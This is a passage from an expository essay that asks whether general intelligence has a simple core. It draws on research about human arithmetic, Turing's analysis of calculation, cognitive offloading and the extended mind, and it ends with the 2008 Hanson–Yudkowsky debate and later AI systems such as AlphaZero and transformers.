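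Kalinova and colleagues stress that these recordings do not show that any of the regions is specifically for arithmetic. They compared calculation with looking at a small star, not with another demanding task. Much of the activity they recorded could reflect attention or working memory, and it is hard to distinguish from activity in the multiple-demand network. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) cites a brain-scan study that compared arithmetic with tasks involving language, attention and memory. Most of the regions active in arithmetic were also active in the other tasks, though part of the left angular gyrus and some inner parietal areas responded more specifically to arithmetic.

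### A learned procedure and whatever runs it

The argument from arithmetic to a simple core is that humans did not evolve an organ for long multiplication, so they must learn and carry out the procedure using something that did not evolve for arithmetic. Presumably they use the same thing to learn recipes, legal rules and card games.

The worked example supports most of this. Apart from the number facts, nearly every skill it uses would be useful in other fields: following steps in order, holding one result in memory while working out another, and recognising when the task is finished. The argument that the "something" is a single capacity is weaker. Recall, attention and updating might be separate abilities that long multiplication combines, which is roughly how Cosmides and Tooby think people manage chess and statistics.

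Jacob Cannell, who holds that the brain learns all its significant skills by one method, has debated a similar example with the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis. They agree that the brain's learning method is fairly simple and that the genome specifies little besides that method and the brain's basic layout. Ruthenis thinks that some learners, given the right design, size and experience, also learn an algorithm for general intelligence. He asked Cannell what happens when a person grasps how to add. Ruthenis argued that people surely do not memorise the sum of every pair of numbers, and that they are not more powerful than animals merely because they can memorise more sums.

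Cannell answered that most people memorise a small table of one-digit sums and a short mental program for applying it to longer numbers. Some also learn shortcuts, and a few learn faster methods that handle several digits at once. In his view, a universal learner with enough size and training will acquire any such skill, so there is no further algorithm for evolution or engineers to find.

Ignoring order, there are 45 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, and 4,095 sums of two two-digit numbers. Someone who had only memorised all 4,095 could not add three-digit numbers, but someone who knows the 45 and how to carry can add numbers of any length. Ruthenis is therefore right that grasping addition is more than memorising sums, and Cannell's answer allows for this, since it includes a program. They disagree about whether learning such programs takes anything more than ordinary learning in a large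 brain. People's ability to learn addition cannot settle this, because both of them expect it.

### An inherited sense of number

One objection is that people bring more than general abilities to arithmetic, since they also have the rough sense of quantity that Pantsar distinguishes from arithmetic proper. Vogel and De Smedt (2021), in *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, describe how this sense improves with age. Six-month-old babies can tell two sets apart if one has twice as many objects as the other. By four or five, children can distinguish sets in a ratio of 3 to 4, and adults can distinguish 7 to 8. Monkeys have neurons in a matching part of the parietal lobe that each respond most to a particular number of objects, and less and less to numbers further from it.

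In the standard model, the brain represents a number *n* as a bell curve centred on *n*, with a width proportional to *n*. The overlap between two curves then depends only on the ratio between the numbers, so 8 and 16 are as easy to tell apart as 80 and 160. By the adult ratio, a person could just distinguish 888 dots from about 1,015, but not from 889. Number sense might therefore help someone reject 8,880 as the answer to 37 × 24, but it could not produce the exact answer, 888.

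Brain injuries can affect exact arithmetic and estimation separately. Dowker describes a patient, Mr N, who could not reliably add 2 and 2 but could still say which of two two-digit numbers was larger and reject wildly wrong answers to additions. Another patient failed at such approximate tasks but could still give some exact answers learned by rote.

Children might still build exact arithmetic on number sense. Vogel and De Smedt judge the evidence for this to be weak, and say that training number sense has not clearly improved arithmetic. *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities* reports one result in favour of the idea. Pakistani children who had practised adding sets of dots approximately did exact sums faster than children who had practised with line lengths or brightness, and were just as accurate. But their number sense was no sharper than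 the other children's, so better number sense is unlikely to explain the gain. The practice may simply have got them thinking about addition.

Number sense is an inherited, specialised ability that gives numerals part of their meaning. This is a reason to doubt that arithmetic depends on a general capacity alone, but it does not explain how people carry out a calculation.

### Losing one operation and keeping the others

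Dowker reviews many cases in which an injury damaged some arithmetic abilities more than others, which one might not expect if a single capacity ran all arithmetic. Some patients were much worse at subtraction than at addition. This cannot be simply because subtraction is harder, since another patient was much worse at addition and multiplication than at subtraction. One patient lost the ability to multiply but could still add, subtract and divide. Another could subtract large numbers when no borrowing was involved, but struggled with smaller numbers that required it.

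People can also be good at one of recalling number facts, carrying out procedures and understanding arithmetic while being poor at another. A man known as DRC had trouble recalling number facts after a stroke, but could estimate and reason about numbers normally. Other patients still knew number facts but no longer understood what the operations mean. Healthy people's abilities can be nearly as uneven. One university student with a top grade in A-level mathematics did extremely well on a set of numerical tests but scored zero on subtraction with borrowing.

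No one thinks we evolved a module for borrowing in subtraction, so learning must have produced at least some of these separate parts, as it does with reading. Dowker finds that children's arithmetic is already uneven at age four, though their scores on most of her tasks were correlated.

The separate parts may not even correspond to operations such as multiplication and subtraction. Göbel and colleagues studied RM, a 19-year-old psychology student with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty in learning arithmetic. Her general ability, reading and working memory were average. She was significantly worse than 18 other students at multiplication but not at subtraction. RM usually works out the products that other people remember, often by counting on her fingers, and during multiplication her brain showed unusually strong activity in regions that most people use for calculation procedures. Göbel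 and colleagues conclude that the brain has partly separate networks for recalling and for calculating, and that multiplication uses whichever one the person relies on. RM's difficulty may therefore not be a fault in a system for multiplication. However, she is only one person, and some of the differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Other recordings only partly fit this. Kalinova and colleagues found no difference between addition and subtraction, perhaps because people used the same procedure for both. *Common brain regions underlying different arithmetic operations* reports that parts of both frontal lobes and one parietal area were active in all four operations, while other areas were active in only some.

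### An expert calculator

Rüdiger Gamm can work out ninth powers and fifth roots in his head and divide one prime number by another to 60 decimal places, but his skill seems to come more from practice than from an exceptional general capacity. He was bad at arithmetic at school and took it up at about 20, when he came across a method for finding the day of the week for any date. He then trained for up to four hours a day to win bets on a television show.

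*Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy* (Pesenti, Seron and colleagues, 1999) attributes a prodigy's skill to very efficient long-term memory, knowledge of calculation methods and a good short-term memory. He has learned tables of squares, cubes and roots, so he can recall a two-digit square in just over a second. A problem such as 68 × 76 takes him seven steps with six intermediate results, and after some practice he needed about five seconds for each such problem.

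Gamm's short-term memory is good mainly for numbers. He can repeat 11 digits, compared with about seven for other people, but his memory for letters is ordinary. Brain scans showed that he used many of the same regions as other people, plus some that normally help to store and recall events. The researchers think he keeps his intermediate results in long-term memory, which has far more room than working memory. He seems to have got round the usual limit on working memory by building a specialised skill, as an adaptable learner would.

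### Market children and school problems

If people used one general capacity for every arithmetic procedure, a child who could calculate in one setting should be able to do so in another. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested this with children who work in Indian markets.

In Kolkata, undercover researchers bought odd amounts of goods from 201 of these children. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out both prices, add them to get 37 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. On each of three purchases, at least 95 percent of the children were right by their second try, and most of them did the sums in their heads. But on a standard school test, only 54 percent could subtract one two-digit number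 from another, and only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Most had reached the school year in which pupils learn division.

The results in Delhi were similar. Of 400 working children, at least 96 percent got each purchase right, but only 15 percent could do the division. Among 200 schoolchildren of the same age who did not sell anything, 56 percent could divide. Yet only about 60 percent of these schoolchildren could work out the amount due in a pretend market, even with paper and unlimited time. In a later test with a time limit and no paper, only 10 percent of another group gave the correct change.

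The researchers also wrote a problem that should have been familiar to both groups, about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two kinds of vegetable. On the first try, 36 percent of the working children and 1 percent of the schoolchildren got it right. Nerves and motivation do not seem to explain such differences. Encouragement made the working children less stressed but no more accurate, and rewards did not improve either group's scores.

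Working children often simplified a problem, for instance by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 + 43. Many schoolchildren instead solved 24 × 8 by writing out eight 24s and adding them, or by counting tally marks. Banerjee and colleagues think that working children fall back on half-learned school methods when a problem looks like schoolwork, and that schoolchildren have no other methods.

The children transferred more of their skill than one might conclude from these figures. Market traders probably have little need for long division, so the school test partly measured something the children had not practised. The researchers also read out additions and multiplications in two forms, using the same numbers, once about concrete things and once about numbers alone. The working children got 72 percent of the concrete problems and 64 percent of the abstract ones right, while the schoolchildren got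 73 and 78 percent. The working children's eight-point gap is much smaller than the one between 96 and 15 percent. The skill also carried over quite well within the market. In hypothetical sales, 96 percent of the Delhi children were right about their own goods at the usual price, 88 percent at a new price, and 61 percent when there were two items priced in an unfamiliar way.

This gradual decline is hard to reconcile with a mind that applies one unchanging process to everything, since the two kinds of problem are far more alike than chess and Go. A learner that builds each skill from the examples it meets would behave much more like these children. The study is still compatible with a general ability to learn, because the working children had evidently discovered good methods for themselves.

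### How the four claims fare

The unity claim can still be true if the common capacity is a way of learning and carrying out procedures, using a working memory that many tasks share, but not if the claim means that an adult does all arithmetic with one undivided ability. It also has to allow for number sense, which people do not get from general learning.

Arithmetic is compatible with the small-difference claim and may illustrate it. At the third step of 37 × 24, a person is holding in mind 148, a 4, a carried 1 and her place in the procedure. If a chimpanzee can keep only one to three items in mind, as Read and colleagues estimate, it would lose track at that point even if it had learned the times tables. A modest increase in working memory could then make multiplication possible. However, some tests suggest that chimpanzees can hold more items than this, and the example does not explain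 how they would learn the tables.

The school method of arithmetic consists of the 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, a table of small sums, and a few rules about carrying and shifting. Its shortness is less direct evidence that general intelligence has a short description than it appears, because describing the method doesn't describe people's ability to learn it. A calculator contains an equally short procedure but cannot learn the rules of a card game.

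A calculator can multiply without any general capacity, so human arithmetic offers little support for the claim that general intelligence requires a simple core. A better test would be whether a machine can learn procedures its designers never thought of without relying on one method to learn them all.

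## Calculating with paper and machines

People who lose track of 37 × 24 in their heads can usually do it on paper. The partial products, 148 and 740, stay on the page, so they only have to remember the digits they are working on and perhaps a carried digit. For some calculations, the remaining work is so simple that a very small machine could do it.

### Two states and a table

In written addition, a person works from right to left and is always in one of two states, carry or no carry. Two are enough because the largest possible total for a column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so she never carries more than 1. She looks up the two digits in a memorised table of 100 pairs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and adds 1 if she is in the carry state. Then she writes down the last digit of the total and moves one column to the left. This is how she adds 674 and 583:

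| Column | State on arrival | Digits | Total | Writes | State on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | No carry | 4 and 3 | 7 | 7 | No carry |
| Tens | No carry | 7 and 8 | 15 | 5 | Carry |
| Hundreds | Carry | 6 and 5 | 12 | 2 | Carry |
| Thousands | Carry | None | 1 | 1 | No carry |

The answer is 1,257. Adding numbers with a thousand digits takes more paper, but the same two states and 100 pairs are enough. Computer scientists call a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory a finite automaton.

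To do long multiplication, a person has to return to digits she has already used and reread her intermediate results. No finite automaton can multiply numbers of every length in a single pass over their digits, however many states it has. It would need to move back and forth and write down intermediate results.

### Turing's human computer

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) used the word “computer” to mean a person doing calculations. He wanted to find out what such a person could work out by following rules, so he reduced calculation on paper to its simplest parts.

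The paper can be a long strip of squares, because a second dimension is convenient but never essential. The person uses a finite number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost the same. She can take in only a few squares at a glance, so nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. She also has a finite number of “states of mind”, because she would confuse states that were too similar. In each step she changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and she may also change her state of mind. Her current state and the symbols in front of her determine each step.

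A machine with matching states, now called a Turing machine, can go through the same steps. Turing admitted that his case for the analysis ultimately rested on intuition. But in the same year, the logician Emil Post independently described a very similar process, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing them according to a fixed list of directions. In *Turing and Post on Computability*, Epstein and Carnielli (1989) find the resemblance surprising.

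Turing also gave a version in which the person needs no lasting state of mind. She does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets about it. She can still finish the calculation if she always leaves a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. Everything about the progress of the calculation is then on paper.

Turing then designed a single machine that can do the work of any other. A machine's rules form a finite table, so they fit on the tape as a string of symbols. The universal machine finds the rule that applies, writes down what the other machine would have done, and repeats. Computational universality is this ability to carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop has it, apart from its limited memory, while a simple pocket calculator does not.

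### How small a universal machine can be

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked in 1956 how small a universal machine could be. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) survey the answers, including their own machine with 15 states and two symbols. Its table has 30 entries, each specifying a symbol to write (one bit), a direction to move (one bit) and the next state (four bits). The whole table therefore takes 180 bits, about as much as 23 letters of text.

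Machines can be even smaller if they are only weakly universal, which means that they need an endless pattern on the tape before they start. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) describes one with two states and four symbols, and Calude (2011) lists one with two states and three symbols. Neary and Woods also mention a universal neural network with nine neurons, though of an unusually elaborate kind.

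A large system also needs to do very little to be universal. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a language model that accepts only a limited length of text is a finite automaton. He connected one of Google's models, a network with 540 billion adjustable numbers, to an external memory and wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states of Neary and Woods's machine. The model only had to do the job of a 30-entry table by responding correctly to a finite set of prompts, and it did so without further training. The memory made the system universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later proved that a language model can be universal without a separate memory if it can keep adding to its own text without limit.

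### A small core with a large notebook

These results suggest an argument for a simple core:

1. A very small set of operations, with enough external memory, can carry out any computation.
2. What any specialised module does is a computation.
3. So a mind with those operations and enough memory could do the work of any module, if it had the right instructions.
4. So a general mind does not need a built-in module for each task.

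Anyone who accepts that minds compute should accept this conclusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly described brains as approximate Turing machines. But the argument does not show that human minds are built this way, and its third step does not specify where the instructions come from.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues for the much stronger claim that AGI must be possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, and a brain is a physical object. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he adds that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can equalise. On this view humans are “universal explainers”, meaning that anyone who can create explanations could in principle understand anything that can be understood.

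Deutsch takes his account of how people do this from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, and every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If Deutsch is right, both the unity claim and the necessity claim are true.

Deutsch also has a theory of how the ability evolved. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before she can make a fire herself. He thinks evolution favoured this kind of guessing because it preserved useful skills, not because it led to new ones. As evidence, he points out that technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. But early humans may have had too little accumulated knowledge to build on, as Henrich's work suggests,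 so the slow change is weak evidence for his theory.

### Running a program is not the same as understanding

Computational universality cannot be what makes people explainers, because it is too easy to achieve. A table of 180 bits is universal but explains nothing. A chimpanzee as well trained as Matsuzawa's Ai could perhaps learn 30 fixed responses, using a token on the tape to mark the current state. With enough tape and patience, she would be a universal computer too. Deutsch thinks that apes cannot explain anything and describes all existing computer programs as having no idea what they are doing, so he would presumably agree that universality is not enough. His thesis therefore depends much more on Popper's theory of knowledge than on Turing's mathematics.

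Emulating a thought also differs from having it. A woman could carry out an AGI's program by hand, one instruction at a time, and after many years write out the design of a new engine without understanding the engine. Deutsch could reply that he means adding speed and memory to her brain, so that she would follow the reasoning herself. But someone who expects AI to surpass people could accept this reply, because it implies that AI would surpass people without those additions.

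Time is also a severe limit. At one step a second, a person would need almost 32 years without sleep to carry out a billion steps, while an ordinary processor needs about a second. Very small universal machines are slow because they need many more steps to do the same work. Neary and Woods report that their smallest standard machines need at most about *t*⁶ steps, ignoring a constant factor, to imitate *t* steps of another Turing machine. If *t* is 1,000, that could mean 10¹⁸ steps, which would take almost 32 years even at a billion steps a second. This was still an improvement, because the smallest known universal machines had seemed exponentially slow for decades. So even a mind that could do everything with one small set of operations would have a good reason to build specialised parts.

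The biggest gap in the argument is between following a procedure and finding one. Turing's human computer already has her rules. More than 10⁵³ different tables are possible with 15 states and two symbols, and hardly any of them would do anything useful. Turing also proved that no general procedure can determine from a machine's table whether it will keep producing digits forever or get stuck. An intelligent system therefore needs good guesses about which procedures to try, and universality does not provide them. A universal computer has an extremely short description, but the short-description claim is about a system that can find procedures, and its description might be much longer.

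### What people write down and what they forget

Turing's computer writes down whatever her rules tell her to, but people in ordinary life must decide for themselves what to write down. Offloading is psychologists' term for moving part of a mental task onto something outside the head, such as a notebook or a phone. People are fairly sensible about what they offload. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people who could save word pairs on a computer before a memory test saved the hardest ones. *Offloading items from memory* describes earlier work in which people with less short-term memory offloaded more often.

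But people also offload more than they need to. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people drag numbered circles off a screen in order. A few circles had to go to a particular side, which a colour indicated for two seconds. People could remember the side and earn 10 points for each correct circle, or move the circle next to that side as a reminder and earn fewer. Someone who gets 60 percent right from memory averages 6 points per circle. If they get 100 percent right with reminders, they should choose reminders only when each correct circle would then earn more than 6 points. In experiments like this, people consistently choose reminders too often.

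One reason is that people rely on their confidence, which may be mistaken, as Boldt and Gilbert (2019) note in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*. Habit also matters. *Get the unbalance right* reports that people offload more if they were able to do so earlier. In five practice trials, Ngai and Gilbert had people predict how well they would remember and then told them how well they had done. This training made their later predictions more accurate and brought their use of reminders closer to the ideal. Making predictions without feedback did not help.

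Offloading also has a drawback. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window to another, with only one window visible at a time. For half of the students, the window with the original took two seconds to open.

| Average per arrangement | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the original | 3.6 | 2.3 |
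| Time to copy it, not counting delays | 49 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Pictures put in the right place in a later surprise test | 5.9 of 12 | 7.1 of 12 |

Students who could look again freely worked faster and remembered less. In another experiment, students who knew about the memory test looked less often and remembered more. In a third, some students had to offload as much as possible, but those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss. People with a tool therefore seem to remember less mainly because they don't try to remember.

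This casts doubt on Deutsch's claim that technology can simply equalise memory. A person who knows that 3 × 37 is 111 may notice that 37 × 24 is just 8 × 111. If the fact is only in her notebook, she has to think of looking for it.

### An abacus in the imagination

Some people learn to calculate on an abacus, a frame with a column of beads for each digit, and then work without it by picturing the beads and moving them in their imagination. Experts can calculate rapidly while talking, although talking disrupts most people's arithmetic. They have more trouble calculating while making other movements. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) concludes from work with children in India that users store the imagined abacus in visual working memory as a series of columns.

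Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary children could learn this and whether it would improve their mental abilities more generally. They randomly divided 204 children at a school for poor families in Vadodara, India, into two groups. For three years, one group had three hours of abacus lessons a week and the other had three extra hours of conventional mathematics.

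The abacus group finished 0.6 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, which puts its average child ahead of about 73 percent of the other group. Its lead on standardised tests was smaller, at 0.24 and 0.13. The lessons did not improve the children's working memory or other basic abilities, but how much they gained depended partly on their spatial working memory at the start. Based on a later trial that lasted only one year, Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2018) advised caution about using the method as a short-term measure (*A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*).

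Children who calculate with an imagined abacus hold its beads in visual working memory, which did not evolve for that purpose. This fits well with the idea of an adaptable learner. But practice improved the children's arithmetic without improving their learning or memory in general, and working memory still limits an imagined abacus in ways that it doesn't limit a real one.

### Whether the notebook is part of the mind

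Some philosophers would object to treating paper as a mere aid. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Inga and Otto want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The philosopher Brie Gertler, who criticizes their argument, explains that it would also make a calculator part of someone's mind if she always carried and used it.

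In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a mathematician's thinking may depend on her pencil without the pencil being part of her thinking, and they accuse Clark of confusing the two. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to them, recounts their joke that Clark would say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke is a little unfair, since no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and neurons are certainly part of the mind. However, Wheeler agrees that dependence alone does not make a tool part of a person's thinking, even when the person could not manage without it. His example is long multiplication, which pen and paper turn into a series of simple problems.

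Whether the paper counts as part of the mind matters little to the dispute about a simple core, because either way the person recognises digits and follows the procedure while the paper stores the results. It does affect comparisons between people and machines. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then it is unfair to test people without paper, and a machine's calculator should count as part of the machine.

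### A digital mind that is bad at arithmetic

*Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes the common assumption that an AGI would be excellent at arithmetic because computers are. A hobbyist can build a simple arithmetic circuit in a weekend, yet people take years to learn the same operations and still do them slowly and badly. The essay attributes this far more to learning than to neurons, because people fit arithmetic into visual and verbal systems they already have. A machine that first learned other things might end up with an equally clumsy method.

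The argument is sound because the arithmetic a computer does to run a mind is not automatically available to that mind. A computer running a neural network does many exact multiplications, but they only determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. The network cannot use them to find 37 × 24, just as a person cannot use the chemistry of her neurons to answer a chemistry question.

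Several readers replied that the machine could use a calculator program. Another pointed out that people can use calculators too, so the machine's only advantage would be a faster connection. That may understate the advantage, since programs can exchange numbers far faster than a person can type. Language models now use such tools routinely. But a calculator is only useful to someone who knows what to enter. In the Indian markets, a buyer with a calculator would still have to turn 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram into 0.8 × 20, and realise that an answer of 160 rupees could not be right.

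## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the learning systems built since

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks. Much of the argument depended on what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would be enough to build a mind, while Hanson thought it would take a great deal of knowledge and many small improvements. Neither foresaw today's leading systems, which start from fairly short programs and learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

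### Architecture and content

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and later summaries. Both men used "architecture" for the basic design of a mind and "content" for what fills it. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His example of a deep insight was Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, which a program can use to look for causes in any kind of data. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of that size, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He had little patience with plans to build AI without understanding intelligence, such as running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain.

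Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, and he had many of the key ideas decades early. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also compared minds to cities. Few people would leave New York for a better-designed city in the desert, because New York's value comes from its many people and the particular things they do.

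Hanson counted as content both facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, such as a baby's inherited expectations about which patterns matter. This makes the line between content and architecture hard to draw. In 2011 he agreed that a brain-sized machine could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but said he would call most of the difference content, while Yudkowsky might call it architecture. Their real disagreement was over whether that difference would come from one or two things or from a million little ones.

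### Forecasts that events have tested

The clearest test was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its staff enter facts by hand in a logical form, for example by linking “Bob” to “engineer” with the relation “works as”, and a separate program draws conclusions from them. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so people would have to enter knowledge until a system knew enough to learn by reading. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

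Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of the knowledge in Cyc was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would prove to contain no knowledge about the real world. Hanson replied that a person who heard random strings instead of words could not hold a conversation either.

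In 2023 a LessWrong contributor searched the book for forecasts that events had since tested, and scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Winner in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
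| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one AI project help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much, with the right design | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

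The scorer rated Hanson slightly ahead overall. Hanson had partly retreated from his position on Cyc by 2011, writing in *Debating Yudkowsky* that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

The verdict on sharing drew the most objections. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each learned about apples would store the idea so differently that they would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as new technologies usually do after an early period of variety. AI designs did converge on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights.

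But readers pointed out that companies usually train a new language model from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. Averaging two networks generally requires that they started with the same numbers and went through the same early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already transferring abilities by training one model on examples written by another. Both sides have a point, because methods spread easily from one project to another while the learned numbers mostly do not. Much of what one model has learned can reach another only through text, as it would reach a person.

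Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. The scorer's best evidence for Hanson is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current AI boom in 2012. Its main components already existed, but graphics chips let its makers train a much bigger network. One commenter estimated that algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used per training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another objected that researchers in 2008 would have got further with a copy of the 2017 paper on transformers than with a shipment of modern chips.

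A later comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggests that a forecast may have been too vague to score if people still disagree about it once the outcome is known. For instance, Yudkowsky has said that he argued in the debate for designs that would work across many fields, and that the language model GPT-3 turned out both simpler and more general than he had argued. The scorer searched the book but found no clear forecast of this kind.

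### One method for three board games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by a single method. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice. For any position, a neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to select which lines of play to explore, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays many games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

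AlphaZero beat the strongest existing program in each game. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one that played chess could not play Go. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that one method can master several games, but it provides little evidence about whether a single trained system can.

Yudkowsky thought that a predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, strongly supported his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Go is also an unusually favourable case, since a computer that knows the rules can generate practice games without limit. For the video game StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map, DeepMind's program began by imitating human games. (The scorer says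 that OpenAI's program for Dota 2 also needed human data, but it learned by playing itself, with rewards that its designers had shaped by hand.)

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, describes many similar cases in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves defeated those that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get.

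Sutton's examples relied on built-in human knowledge more than he suggests. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 also judged positions using thousands of features that experts had helped choose. Sutton grants that image-recognition networks still had a few built-in assumptions, such as that the same pattern may appear anywhere in a picture.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" combines parts of both positions from 2008. He wants researchers to build in only the methods for finding knowledge, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence means being able to learn things. But he also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and credits progress mainly to computing power, as Hanson did. Unlike Lenat, he thinks machines should collect the content themselves.

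### One design for text, pictures and robots

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text. It cuts its input into pieces, such as short strings of letters, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each piece's numbers with information from other pieces, giving the most weight to those it has learned to treat as relevant. A small network, the same for every piece, then processes the result. Little of this is specific to language, so engineers can use the same design for pictures cut into small squares, computer code treated as text, or a robot arm's movements written as a series of numbers.

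In 2022 DeepMind trained a single transformer, called Gato, on 604 tasks. It used the same 1.2 billion learned numbers to chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. This went beyond AlphaZero, which needed a different set of numbers for each game. But Gato was mediocre at many of its tasks, and it learned the games by imitating specialised programs that had already mastered them.

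The general-purpose models of late 2026 are far more capable. They hold conversations, interpret pictures and carry out long software projects, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These abilities bear on what Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in 2021. He said GPT-3 was some evidence that larger networks would lead to general intelligence, but he still expected general intelligence to take more than adding layers. He also thought a model could learn to defend a position against an economics professor by rephrasing what others had written, and still be unable to do science.

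The new proofs show that language models can do more than rephrase. But they do not show whether adding layers was enough, because developers now also train the models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check.

### A few large improvements or many small ones

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones, which sounds like Hanson's account of technology. A reader of the 2023 scoring instead attributed most of the difference to more computing power, and expected a system with very simple code to match GPT-4 within two or three years.

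Researchers had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid improvements in a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, the changes separating the modern transformer from an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, saved a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7.

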